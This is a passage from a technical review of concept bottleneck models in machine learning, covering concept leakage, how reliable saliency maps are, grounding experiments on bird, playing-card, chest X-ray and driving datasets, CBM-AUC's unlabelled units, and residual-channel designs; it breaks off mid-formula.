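| Oracle | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model beat the oracle on every concept. For the tenth feature, its error was 0.44 and the oracle's was 0.80. If a concept score were just an imperfect copy of the radiologist's rating, its mistakes would add no information about severity, so a head that used it could at best match the oracle. The score must therefore have contained information about severity that the true rating does not, which is how Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage.

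One unit is enough for this because severity and the unit's output are both single numbers. Joint training can put the network's whole estimate of severity into a unit that is supposed to represent, say, one bone spur. The other nine concepts then add little, and including them lowered the joint model's error only from 0.47 to 0.42. Koh and colleagues' standard network, trained without a bottleneck, had an error of 0.441, about the same as the best one-concept joint model.

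Margeloiu and colleagues considered the sequential and independent models similar to the oracle, and explained that neither model's training encourages it to learn severity before the concept layer. But the sequential model also had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts and the same error on the tenth. The average gap was 0.05, and the standard deviations between runs were all below 0.01. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that graded scores leak even when the concept predictor never receives the label.

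The experiment deliberately uses an incomplete set of concepts, so it shows what joint training does when important concepts are missing. It doesn't measure leakage in the ordinary ten-concept model. With all ten concepts, the oracle's error of 0.16 means the true ratings nearly determine the grade, and the joint model did no better than the sequential one. Margeloiu and colleagues also used only λ = 1 for the X-rays, and acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this choice.

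### Which concepts the head relies on

On CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues applied IG to the task head, with concept scores rather than pixels as the inputs, to measure how much each concept contributes to the predicted species. They then compared these importances with those of an oracle that receives the true concepts. R², the share of the variation in one set of importances that the other accounts for, was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training. They concluded that the models use concept scores as stand-ins for information about the species.

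This evidence is weaker than the X-ray result. The 112 class-level concepts identify every species with some redundancy, so two heads can weight them differently and still give the same answers. The R² between the sequential and joint models was 0.07, lower than either model's agreement with the oracle. Margeloiu and colleagues did not report a comparison between two oracles trained from different starting points, which would have shown how much disagreement is normal. The joint model's λ on CUB was 0.01, so training put little pressure on its scores to match the concepts.

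Margeloiu and colleagues judged CBMs by whether they show which concepts matter, predict the label from the concepts alone, and improve when a user corrects a concept. They suggested that only independent training may achieve all three. For the effect of corrections, they relied on Koh and colleagues' earlier interventions. Independent models gained most from corrections in those experiments, although Margeloiu and colleagues wrote the opposite in their own figure caption.

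### Wings, legs and bills

The saliency maps concern grounding, the other sense of faithfulness. All the published maps show birds. For "wing pattern", Margeloiu and colleagues computed a separate IG map for each possible answer (solid, spotted and striped) and averaged the three. The result covered the entire bird in both the joint and the independent model. For "leg colour", they used plain gradients, IG and SmoothGrad, and none of the three highlighted the leg. Maps for "bill shape" also concentrated on areas outside the bill. The models had predicted all these concepts correctly, and the photographs came from their training data.

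The independent model's maps are the most informative because its concept predictor never received a species label, so leakage from joint training cannot explain them. CUB's class-level concept labels can explain the maps, because they let a network infer "leg colour" from the species. If this is the cause, changing the training method will not fix the problem.

### Whether the maps can be trusted

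The researchers judged three kinds of concept by eye in a few photographs, which is too little evidence for the claim that none of the concepts has a meaningful place in the image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) makes the same criticism of papers on detecting fake images, arguing that a reader cannot tell from a few illustrative maps whether a method has found something or just tends to highlight certain positions, such as the centre.

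Saliency methods can also produce convincing pictures that depend little on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output towards the input. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change substantially. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

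Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The result for IG was mixed. In its maps of a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomised, but the positive and negative signs became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomisation began.

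The outline survives even when the gradients are meaningless because IG multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. This multiplication can also hide parts of the image. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black ball can never show up on such a map if black is coded as zero, and with a black baseline the same would apply to a black wing. Margeloiu and colleagues avoided this by using random noise as the baseline for their "wing pattern" maps, but the bird's outline can still show through.

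The "wing pattern" result is therefore doubtful, because IG multiplies by the image, which could by itself produce a map that covers the whole bird. The "leg colour" result is more reliable. Neither Gradients nor SmoothGrad highlighted the leg, and these methods don't multiply by the image. Both also changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels.

Later work has questioned the sanity checks themselves. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score on a common version of the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also blurred parts of images to test whether the regions a map marked as important affected the output. On this test, LRP and guided backpropagation clearly outperformed gradients and IG, almost the reverse of the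 2018 ranking. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the checks depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. A method that fails may therefore still be useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that passing does not guarantee that a method is informative.

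Sundararajan and colleagues admitted a more basic difficulty when they introduced IG. If a map highlights the wrong region, either the model or the saliency method could be at fault, and they knew of no empirical test to tell which. Margeloiu and colleagues partly concede this, writing that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. The developers of CBM-AUC later replied to their findings with evidence from driving scenes.

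### Measuring the distance to the right body part

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the bird test with LRP and added a measurement. They trained four CBMs with a VGG-16 backbone on CUB's class-level labels: one independent, one sequential and two joint, one of which had a sigmoid after the concept layer. The models predicted between 94.9% and 96.9% of the concepts correctly.

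The LRP maps again spread over most of the bird, often with the strongest values at the eye. Concepts with similar scores tended to have similar maps. On a photograph of a Bewick's wren, for instance, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" both scored above 0.99 and had nearly the same map, which suggests that the model used the same evidence for both. The models could also predict a concept when the relevant body part was not visible. In a few cases a map fit its concept, such as "dagger-shaped bill" on an elegant tern. But other concepts for that photograph relied on the same pixels, so the bill map alone would have given a user false reassurance.

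Furby and colleagues quantified this using the body-part positions recorded in CUB. For each concept, they measured the distance from the strongest point on the map to the marked position of the part. With LRP on the independent model, the distance was around 100 pixels for most parts, in images 299 pixels wide. Plain gradients gave similar distances, and IG gave distances about a third greater.

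They did not compare these distances with a fixed guess. Always choosing the centre of a 299-pixel square misses a randomly placed point by about 114 pixels on average, and by less if birds tend to sit near the middle of the frame. The strongest point on an LRP map is therefore barely better than a fixed guess, if at all. Measuring distances makes the 2021 finding less dependent on individual judgement, but it still cannot distinguish a badly grounded model from a bad map. The choice of method alone makes a considerable difference, since LRP and IG gave different distances on the same model.

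The step from concepts to species looked more sensible. In the independent model and the joint model with a sigmoid, only concepts predicted as present counted in favour of the species. For one Baltimore oriole, 38 concepts contributed to the independent model's answer, none by more than 7%. In the other two models, concepts predicted as absent often counted for the species and those predicted as present counted against it. Furby and colleagues could not explain this reversal.

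Furby and colleagues blamed the poor grounding partly on CUB's class-level labels, and suggested that labels for each image might lead to better-grounded scores.

### Playing cards and chest X-rays

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by generating pictures of three playing cards on a random background. The concepts are the individual cards, and the label is the type of poker hand, such as a pair or a flush. The position of each card is known, so the location of the evidence for each concept is also known.

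The dataset has three versions, each with 10,000 images. "Random cards" draws from all 52 cards at random. "Poker cards" balances the types of hand, which makes some cards appear together more often than others. In "class-level poker cards", each type of hand always consists of the same three cards, so there are only eleven concepts. For example, the two and four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, always together.

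Furby and colleagues used LRP to measure what share of a concept's positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. An even spread would give 33%. In models trained on random cards or poker cards, the share was between 70% and 80% for most concepts. It was 30% to 40% in a standard network of the same design trained without concept labels. In the class-level version, the share was low for most concepts.

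The exceptions help explain the cause. The four of clubs appears in two types of hand with different companions, so the model had to find the card itself, and the map shows that it did. In training, the model could correctly report both the two of hearts and the four of hearts by detecting only one of them, so it did not have to learn to tell them apart. The five of clubs also had a high share, but only because the model used it as evidence for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts too.

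Concept accuracy did not reflect these differences. It was above 99.8% for every CBM trained on the cards, and slightly higher on the class-level version than on the other two.

The card results also partly address the objection to saliency maps. LRP spread relevance over whole birds in CUB, but it picked out the right card when the labels made that card useful for the prediction. This makes the diffuse bird maps harder to attribute to a failing of LRP. However, a flat card with clear edges is much easier to isolate than a bird's wing, and the backbones were different.

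Furby and colleagues conclude that good grounding requires accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts. The card experiment supports only the second condition, because the labels were accurate in all three versions. In the class-level version, the models failed because the cards appeared in only six fixed combinations, even though every card marked as present was visible. It therefore remains unclear how much of the trouble on CUB comes from wrong labels and how much from concepts that always occur together.

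They also measured leakage between concepts with the oracle impurity score, which compares how well each learned score predicts the other concepts with how well the true values do. A score of 0 means no difference. It was 0.21 for random cards, 0.19 for poker cards and 0.26 for the class-level version. The differences are modest, but in the class-level models the score for the four of clubs accurately predicted whether the six and nine of diamonds were present, although neither appears in a hand with the four of clubs.

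The results on real images were less clear. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for 14 observations. Furby and colleagues used 13 of these as concepts, including a collapsed lung area and an enlarged heart, and the fourteenth, "no findings", as the label to predict. A program had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, so some were wrong, and the models trained on them predicted only about 75% of the concepts correctly. For comparison, the researchers made class-level versions from the most common combinations of three, four and five observations.

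With the original per-image labels, different concepts had clearly different maps, and most of the maps shown as examples fell within the areas that radiologists had outlined. With class-level labels, the maps for all the concepts present in an image looked much the same. However, the example maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the 2018 sanity checks, so their fine detail is poor evidence. The broad differences between concepts could still come from the Grad-CAM component, which had passed.

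Even for the best concepts, less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outlined area on average. Models trained with per-image labels did better for collapsed lung areas and for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. Models trained with class-level labels did better for lung opacity, probably because they used the same region for every concept, which happened to be the right one for lung opacity. Negative relevance was distributed almost the same way as positive relevance. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the size of each outline, because relevance spread evenly over the image would score well on a large one.

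Varied per-image labels clearly improved grounding on the card images. On chest X-rays, they made the saliency maps more distinct but did not reliably put them in the right place. They also take more work to produce than a species table. Saralajew and colleagues later compared per-image and species-level labels on CUB, using keypoint, masking and occlusion tests.

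## CBM-AUC: supervised and unsupervised concepts trained together

A CBM uses only labelled concepts, while SENN uses no concept labels. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) combines the two approaches in a model called CBM-AUC. Some units in its concept layer are trained to match human labels, and the rest learn whatever else helps predict the final label. Sawada and Nakamura, who work at the Japanese car-parts maker Aisin, tested the model on birds and driving scenes. They compare the labelled units to knowledge people can put into words, and the unlabelled units to know-how people use but can't state.

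Mahinpei and colleagues had already added an unlabelled unit to a CBM and found that it did not reliably learn the missing concept. CBM-AUC gives such units extra training signals adapted from SENN. The standard SENN code had run out of memory on the CUB bird photographs, so CBM-AUC computes these signals in a way that uses less memory.

### Making SENN affordable for large images

SENN's decoder produces a whole image and usually has the same structure as the encoder, so it adds many parameters. The stability loss also takes a lot of computation because it needs the derivative of every concept score with respect to every pixel value. A frame in the driving dataset has 720 × 1,280 pixels in three colours, or 2,764,800 values. With 30 concepts, the table of derivatives J has about 83 million entries for each training image.

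In CBM-AUC, one backbone turns the image into a list of features h(x), and two small networks use that list to compute the concept scores c(x) and the weights θ(x). The image can then affect the scores and the prediction only through the features. Let H hold the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and K the derivatives of the concept scores with respect to the features. By the chain rule,

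$$(\nabla_x f)^\top = (\nabla_h f)^\top H, \qquad J = KH$$

Substituting both into the expression inside SENN's stability loss gives

$$(\nabla_x f)^\top - \theta^\top J = \big((\nabla_h f)^\top - \theta^\top K\big)H$$

Sawada and Nakamura drop the factor H and penalise only the size of the bracket:

$$\tilde{L}_\theta = \big\| (\nabla_h f)^\top - \theta(x)^\top K \big\|$$

The backbone produces 2,048 features, so for a driving scene K has 61,440 entries, and J has 1,350 times as many. On CUB, J has about 70 times as many entries as K. The backbone can also be any pretrained network, since no decoder has to mirror it.

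The new loss keeps the weights stable when the features change slightly, which is a weaker guarantee than stability when the image changes slightly. Both losses are zero if the bracket is zero. But if a slight change to the pixels shifts the features a great deal, H is large, and SENN's loss can be large even when the bracket is small.

### Replacing the decoder with a matching test

SENN used a decoder to keep information about the image in the concept scores. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep InfoMax, which does this without reconstructing the image. A second network, called the discriminator, receives a representation and a set of image features and predicts whether both came from the same image. It outputs a single number, so it can be much smaller than a decoder. *Establishing Deep InfoMax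 as an effective self-supervised learning methodology in materials informatics* (2024) applies the method to crystals, matching representations to the crystals they came from.

CBM-AUC forms a matched pair from an image's concept scores and its own backbone features, z = [c(x), h(x)]. A mismatched pair keeps the scores but takes the features from another image, z′ = [c(x), h(x′)]. The discriminator d should output 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and the loss is the squared error:

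$$L_{\text{dis}} = \big(d(z) - 1\big)^2 + d(z')^2$$

The concept layer and the discriminator are both trained to lower this loss, unlike the generator and discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which are trained against each other.

Suppose half the images in a driving dataset show a red light and half a green one, and the features record the colour. If a concept unit outputs 0.5 for every image, its score doesn't help the discriminator distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones. The discriminator's best answer is then always 0.5, for a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Suppose instead that the unit outputs 1 for red and 0 for green. If the score and the features disagree, the pair must be a mismatch, and the discriminator can answer 0. If they agree, the pair may still be a mismatch, because a second image drawn at random has the same colour of light half the time. The best answer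 is then 2/3. Matched pairs contribute (1/3)² = 1/9, and mismatched pairs contribute ½ × (2/3)² = 2/9, so the loss falls to 1/3. Training therefore favours the unit that distinguishes red from green.

The link to mutual information is that it measures how far the distribution of matched pairs differs from the distribution of pairs put together independently. If T is the discriminator's score for a pair, one of the bounds that Hjelm and colleagues consider is

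$$I(X; C) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

Raising the right-hand side raises the guaranteed minimum of the mutual information. Hjelm and colleagues found that a loss based on ordinary yes/no classification was more stable than this bound, and argued that the exact value of the mutual information does not matter if the aim is only to increase it. The least-squares loss in CBM-AUC departs further from the formula. Minimising it still encourages the scores and features to depend on each other, since the loss can fall below 0.5 only if they do, but it does not estimate mutual information in bits.

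The matching test has the same ambiguity as reconstruction. An invertible mixing of the concept scores leaves their mutual information with the features unchanged, so the test does not favour separate units for "red light" and "pedestrian" over two mixtures of them.

It also rewards any detail that identifies an image, whether or not it matters for the label. Hjelm and colleagues saw this effect on CIFAR-10 when they trained simple classifiers on representations of 64 numbers. Matching a representation against the whole image gave 43.2% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for a plain autoencoder. Matching it against each small patch gave up to 69.1%, because the representation then had to keep what the patches share. CBM-AUC uses the same layout as the whole-image version. The problem may be milder in CBM-AUC because its matching uses features from a pretrained backbone, which has already discarded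 much of the pixel-level detail.

With both changes, CBM-AUC had about 40% as many parameters as a direct combination of a CBM and SENN. The direct combination would not run on either dataset with the researchers' 32-gigabyte graphics card.

### From scores to a prediction

The prediction has SENN's form, a sum of concept scores multiplied by weights that depend on the image, but the sum now covers both kinds of concept. Suppose a driving model has two labelled units, "traffic light is red" and "obstacle: person", and one unlabelled unit. For one image the scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, and their weights for the action "stop" are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8. The score for "stop" is

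$$0.9 \times 2.0 + 0.1 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 1.80 + 0.15 + 0.48 = 2.43$$

The unlabelled unit contributes 0.48, about a fifth of the total. A user can see the size of that contribution but has to use other evidence to work out what the unit represents.

With m labelled concepts, the full loss over the training images is

$$\sum_i \Big( L_y\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \alpha L_{\text{dis}} + \beta \tilde{L}_\theta + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j\big(c_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big)$$

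The first three terms apply to all the units and reward correct labels, scores that can be matched to their image, and stable weights. The last term applies only to the labelled units and is the usual concept loss of a CBM. No term penalises an unlabelled unit for repeating what a labelled one represents.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked for only a few active concepts per input. CBM-AUC enforces this with a rule called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k highest scores among the unlabelled units and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, scores of 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.7, 0, 0.6 and 0. The designer chooses k instead of tuning the strength of a sparsity penalty. But the rule allows the same number of active units in every image, however simple or crowded the scene, while LCBM's preset activation rate lets the number vary between images.

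The rule left many unlabelled units active. On CUB, the largest model had 112 labelled and 144 unlabelled units, and half of the unlabelled ones stayed active, so a full explanation of one bird photograph can include 72 contributions from concepts without names. On driving scenes, the model had 21 labelled and nine unlabelled units with k = 7, so the rule switched off only two.

### Accuracy on the bird photographs

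The table gives errors on CUB, averaged over three training runs. "Modified SENN" is the version with shared features and a discriminator but no concept labels. Its units have no assigned concepts, so the researchers used linear probes to predict the labelled concepts from its scores.

| Model | Labelled units | Unlabelled units | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 112 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
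| Modified SENN | 0 | 256 | 0.191 | 0.053 |
| CBM-AUC | 112 | 16 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| CBM-AUC | 112 | 144 | 0.177 | 0.028 |

CBM-AUC nearly closed the gap to the standard network of Koh and colleagues, which had an error of 0.175. Sixteen unlabelled units gave most of the improvement, and the further gain with 144 units is within the variation between runs.

The unlabelled units may not account for all of CBM-AUC's improvement over the CBM, because CBM-AUC also replaces the CBM's task head with weights that depend on the image. The modified SENN, which has such weights but no concept labels, also beat the CBM. Separating the two effects would require a model with 112 labelled units, image-dependent weights and no unlabelled units. Sawada and Nakamura treat that model as equivalent to a CBM, but by their own equations its weights would still vary from image to image.

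There is some theoretical reason to expect the unlabelled units themselves to help. Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, studied a three-layer linear network, y = ABx. In a full CBM, every entry of the middle layer Bx must match a labelled concept, while in a partial CBM only some entries must. The expected error on new data, measured as the distance between the true and predicted distributions, is roughly a constant divided by the number of training examples, and the constant depends on the model's structure. Hayashi and Sawada proved an upper bound on this error for the partial model and showed that the bound is lower than the full model's error. Their network uses the same weights A for every input and has none of SENN's losses, so the result applies to a much simpler model than CBM-AUC.

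The lower concept error is harder to explain, since both models had the same concept labels. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that the wider layer lets the model separate explicit from implicit knowledge. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) accordingly lists CBM-AUC as a remedy for leakage, because with more units available, the labelled ones don't have to carry the extra information. But a difference of 0.003 in concept error is weak evidence for this, and the CBM-AUC experiments include no measure of leakage.

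The toy experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues gives partial support. With only two units, one for each labelled concept, either unit predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit lowered this to between 0.68 and 0.69, much of the way to the 0.64 and 0.66 measured in a model with labels for all three concepts.

### What happens when concepts lose their labels

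Sawada and Nakamura also tested directly whether unlabelled units can save labelling work. They replaced a random subset of the 112 labelled bird concepts with unlabelled units, keeping the total in CBM-AUC at 112. The CBM used for comparison had only the remaining labelled concepts.

They measured how well the units matched the human concepts with

$$\bar{r}^2 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j} \max_i \; r^2\big(c_j, \hat{c}_i\big)$$

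where r is the correlation between the true values of concept j and the scores of unit i. For each concept, the formula finds the unit that follows it most closely. A value of 1 means that every concept has a unit that tracks it perfectly.

As concept labels were removed, the CBM's species classification error rose steeply, while CBM-AUC's barely changed. But the match to the human concepts fell similarly in both models. If the unsupervised units had learned the removed concepts, CBM-AUC's match would have stayed about the same. The units therefore made up for the lost concepts in predicting species without representing them.

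The measure is strict because it considers one unit at a time. If one unit encoded the sum of two independent concepts with equal variance and another encoded their difference, each unit would have an r² of only 0.5 with either concept, even though the two units together would still determine both. The fall in the match therefore means that a person reading the units one by one would no longer find the concepts, but it does not prove that the information was lost.

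The steady accuracy also calls for caution, because the network that computes the weights receives the backbone features whatever the units represent, so it could make up for missing concepts by itself. A team that wants only accuracy could do without most of the concept labels, but it could equally use an ordinary network. Getting a unit for a specific concept, such as "black wing", still requires labels for that concept.

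### Driving scenes

Driving scenes make a useful second test because the CUB labels describe species, not individual photographs. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) introduced the BDD-OIA dataset in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. They selected 22,924 five-second clips from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam videos, keeping only scenes with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Online workers marked which of four actions were possible (moving forward, stopping or slowing down, and turning or changing lane to the left or right) and which of 21 reasons applied, such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: car".

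CBM-AUC takes the last frame of each clip as input and uses the reasons as concepts and the actions as labels. The concept labels are instance-level, so 21 concepts for 16,082 training images require about 338,000 entries. The concepts also vary widely in frequency. A green light is the reason in 7,805 cases, and the absence of a lane on the left in only 150.

The results use the F1 score because most actions and reasons are absent from most images. mF1 is the average of the F1 scores for each action or concept, so a rare one counts as much as a common one. The last two rows show models by Xu and colleagues, which predict actions and reasons side by side from the same features, without using the predicted reasons to predict the actions.

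| Model | Action mF1 | Concept mF1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.610 | 0.292 |
| Modified SENN | 0.539 | 0.098 |
| CBM-AUC | 0.658 | 0.342 |
| CBM-AUC with an Inception-v3 backbone | 0.485 | 0.160 |
| Side-by-side model, whole-scene features only | 0.679 | 0.206 |
| Side-by-side model, scene and object features | 0.718 | 0.208 |

CBM-AUC predicted both actions and concepts better than the CBM. Most of its advantage on actions came from the two kinds of turn, where its F1 scores were 0.53 and 0.55, compared with 0.43 and 0.48 for the CBM. Turns are less common in the data than driving on or stopping, and the labelled reasons may describe them less completely.

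The comparison with the side-by-side models is less favourable to CBM-AUC than it appears in the paper. Sawada and Nakamura list an action score of 0.392 for a "Global" model that they describe as using the same simple scene module as CBM-AUC, but that score belongs to a different baseline, a ResNet-101 network. The model by Xu and colleagues that uses only the scene module scored 0.679, slightly above CBM-AUC. The bottleneck model was therefore slightly less accurate on actions here, but much better at predicting concepts.

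Even so, a concept mF1 of 0.342 is low for a model whose explanations depend on those concepts. Some of the errors come from the labels. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a scene labelled "traffic light is green" with no light visible and no reason given for stopping. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing annotations, which left 7,946 training images, less than half of the original number. Sawada and Nakamura also found cases where a single frame does not show whether a turn is possible, and one where their model predicted "no lane on the left", which looked right but was not among the labels.

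On this dataset, a model can predict the correct action from incorrect concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that a model can mistake a pedestrian for a red light and still correctly predict "stop", because both are reasons to stop. The action label would not correct this mistake, and an unlabelled unit has even less to make it respond to only one of them, since responding to both is just as useful for predicting the action.

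### The reply to the 2021 saliency test

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found that a CBM's saliency maps did not highlight the legs and bills of birds. Sawada and Nakamura responded by making Grad-CAM maps for individual units of the driving model. For "obstacle: car" and "traffic light is red", the highlighted areas roughly matched the concepts, so Sawada and Nakamura concluded that the 2021 finding does not hold for every CBM.

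Whether these maps matched their concepts depended on the backbone. CBM-AUC used Faster R-CNN, an object detector trained to locate objects in everyday photographs and then in BDD100K driving scenes. The researchers froze it while they trained the concept layer. When they replaced it with Inception-v3, a network pretrained to classify whole images, the maps for "traffic light is green", "obstacle: car" and "obstacle: person" no longer corresponded to those things. Both versions used the same concept labels, so labelling each image separately was not enough to tie the concept scores to the right parts of the image.

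A poor map from the Inception-v3 model may partly reflect a poorly learned concept, since that model's concept score was less than half that of the other version. The good maps, in turn, may not depend much on the concept layer. A detector trained to outline cars and traffic lights already has features concentrated on those objects, so maps based on these features may highlight them whatever the concept unit has learned. Giving the concept layer random weights would test whether the maps still look sensible without learned concepts. For "obstacle: car", the maps would also need to distinguish the car blocking the way from others parked nearby.

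Like the original criticism, the reply is weak because it depends on judging a few pictures by eye. It also doesn't address the original case, because Sawada and Nakamura published no maps for their bird model, which used Inception-v3. They showed that a CBM can produce plausible maps when its backbone already locates objects. The detector had learned to locate objects from outlines that people drew around them, and the count of concept labels doesn't include that labelling work.

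The maps for unlabelled units were less clear even with Faster R-CNN. One unit's map covered a traffic sign, the signals and the cars in front. Sawada and Nakamura describe such a unit as an entangled set of concepts that people could understand separately, and say that separating them is an open problem.

### A second attempt at the unlabelled units

Later the same year, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) wrote in *C-SENN* that the modified SENN's concepts were hard to interpret in driving scenes. They partly blamed the discriminator, because its true-or-false test does little to keep similar images close together in the concept scores.

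C-SENN drops both the discriminator and the concept labels. A contrastive loss pulls together the scores of images with the same action label and pushes the scores of other images apart. A second loss compares each image with a copy in which white noise replaces everything outside the boxes detected by Faster R-CNN. This loss favours similar scores from each unit for the original and the copy, which encourages the unit to depend on objects. It also penalises correlation between different units so that they don't duplicate one another.

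With 21 unlabelled units, C-SENN reached an action mF1 of 0.618, up from 0.539 for the modified SENN and slightly above the CBM's 0.610. Its maps concentrated on smaller regions. One unit's map, for example, covered the right-hand side of each object, and another's covered the foot. The units correlated little with one another, but also little with the 21 human concepts, and they still responded to several kinds of object.

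Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such units could reveal useful concepts that annotators had not thought of. The right-hand side of an object might matter for a right turn, but they did not alter those regions to see whether the predicted action changed. An advantage of 0.008 over the CBM is also too small to support their suggestion that the learned concepts may be more appropriate than the human ones. Dropping the concept labels altogether lowered accuracy from the 0.658 that CBM-AUC had reached on the same task.

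### Information in the weights, and interventions

The unlabelled scores in CBM-AUC are visible, so using them is not strictly a bypass. However, backbone features can also reach the prediction through the weights, θ(x). Suppose a second image gives the same three concept scores as the earlier example, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, but the weight on "traffic light is red" is 0.5 instead of 2.0. The score for "stop" falls from 2.43 to 1.08 because different backbone features produced a different weight.

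Like SENN, CBM-AUC computes the weights with a network of considerable capacity. On CUB, one layer computes the scores from the features, while three layers compute the weights, using about five times as many parameters, based on the sizes listed in the paper. The stability loss constrains the weights only for small changes in the features. A user can inspect the weights for each image but has no list of the features that determine them.

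*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also objects that, with unlabelled units, part of the prediction no longer depends on concepts that people understand. It proposes closing the accuracy gap without such units by training the step from concepts to labels to imitate an ordinary network. Researchers still combine labelled and unconstrained units, as Espinosa Zarlenga did for one of the baselines in his 2026 experiments.

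Sawada and Nakamura did not test interventions, so it is unknown how well CBM-AUC responds when a user corrects a concept. Suppose the light in the first example is green and a user changes the score for "traffic light is red" from 0.9 to 0. The score for "stop" drops by 1.80, to 0.63. But the unlabelled unit keeps its score of 0.6, and if it also responds to red lights, part of the original mistake remains in the prediction. The weights also stay the same, because the model computes them from the image and not from the corrected scores. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some corrections can lower accuracy even in CBMs.

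## Residual models: keeping unsupervised units from weakening the labelled concepts

In CBM-AUC, an unlabelled unit can still pass part of a mistake on to the prediction after a user corrects the labelled concept. The same problem can occur in any model with a residual channel, which is a set of extra units or a side path that carries information the named concepts miss.

Suppose a driving model computes its score for "stop" as ac + br, where c is the score for the labelled concept "red light" and r is a residual unit that has learned to copy it. As long as c and r agree, only the sum a + b affects the prediction, so a = 2 and b = 0 fit the training data exactly as well as a = 0.2 and b = 1.8. If a user changes c from 1 to 0, the score drops by 2 with the first pair of weights but by only 0.2 with the second. The usual losses on labels and concepts are the same for both pairs, and so is concept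 accuracy.

### Early residual models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou showed how to turn a finished network into a CBM in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They compute concept scores s(x) from the network's features h(x) and fit a sparse linear head to them. If the result is less accurate than the original network, they freeze both parts and fit a second linear model, r, to make up the difference:

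$$\hat{y} = w^\top s(x) + b + r(h(x))$$

Because the concept weights are frozen, the residual r cannot shrink them, and correcting a concept changes the total by as much as it did before r was added. But r may be so large that the correction does not change the predicted label. A user can also drop r to see how well the concepts alone predict the label.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues tested this hybrid in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). The residual improved average performance slightly and had no significant effect on how steeply accuracy rose as they corrected more concepts. However, they chose datasets on which post-hoc CBMs already responded poorly to corrections, so the residual could do little further harm.

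Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, summarise another approach, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022). It rounds the concept scores to 0 or 1 to limit leakage and adds a side channel, also rounded, for the missing information. The model also predicts the concepts one after another, which captures correlations between them and lets a correction to one concept affect the others. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, write that the side channel weakens interventions, but Espinosa Zarlenga counts the version with both additions among the models that still respond well to them.

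### Separating the residual from the concepts

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to stop the residual from repeating the concepts. The model predicts ŷ = f(g(x), r(x)), where g gives the concept scores and r the residual. During training, the head f receives the true concept values, and the label loss updates the residual units but not the concept units. This lets the researchers study leakage into the residual separately from leakage into the concept scores.

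One of their methods, iterative normalisation, puts the concept and residual values for a batch of images side by side in a matrix X and transforms them so that no two columns are correlated:

$$X' = D\,\Lambda^{-1/2} D^\top (X - \mu)$$

Here μ holds the column averages, and D and Λ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The method approaches this result in small steps, so stopping early, for example after two, removes only part of the correlation. If one concept c and one residual unit r each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, full normalisation replaces r with 1.49r − 0.75c and c with 1.49c − 0.75r. The head therefore receives a mix of the concept and the residual unit in place of c.

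The cross-correlation penalty leaves the values as they are and adds a loss. For a batch of b images with concept values C and residual values R, it is

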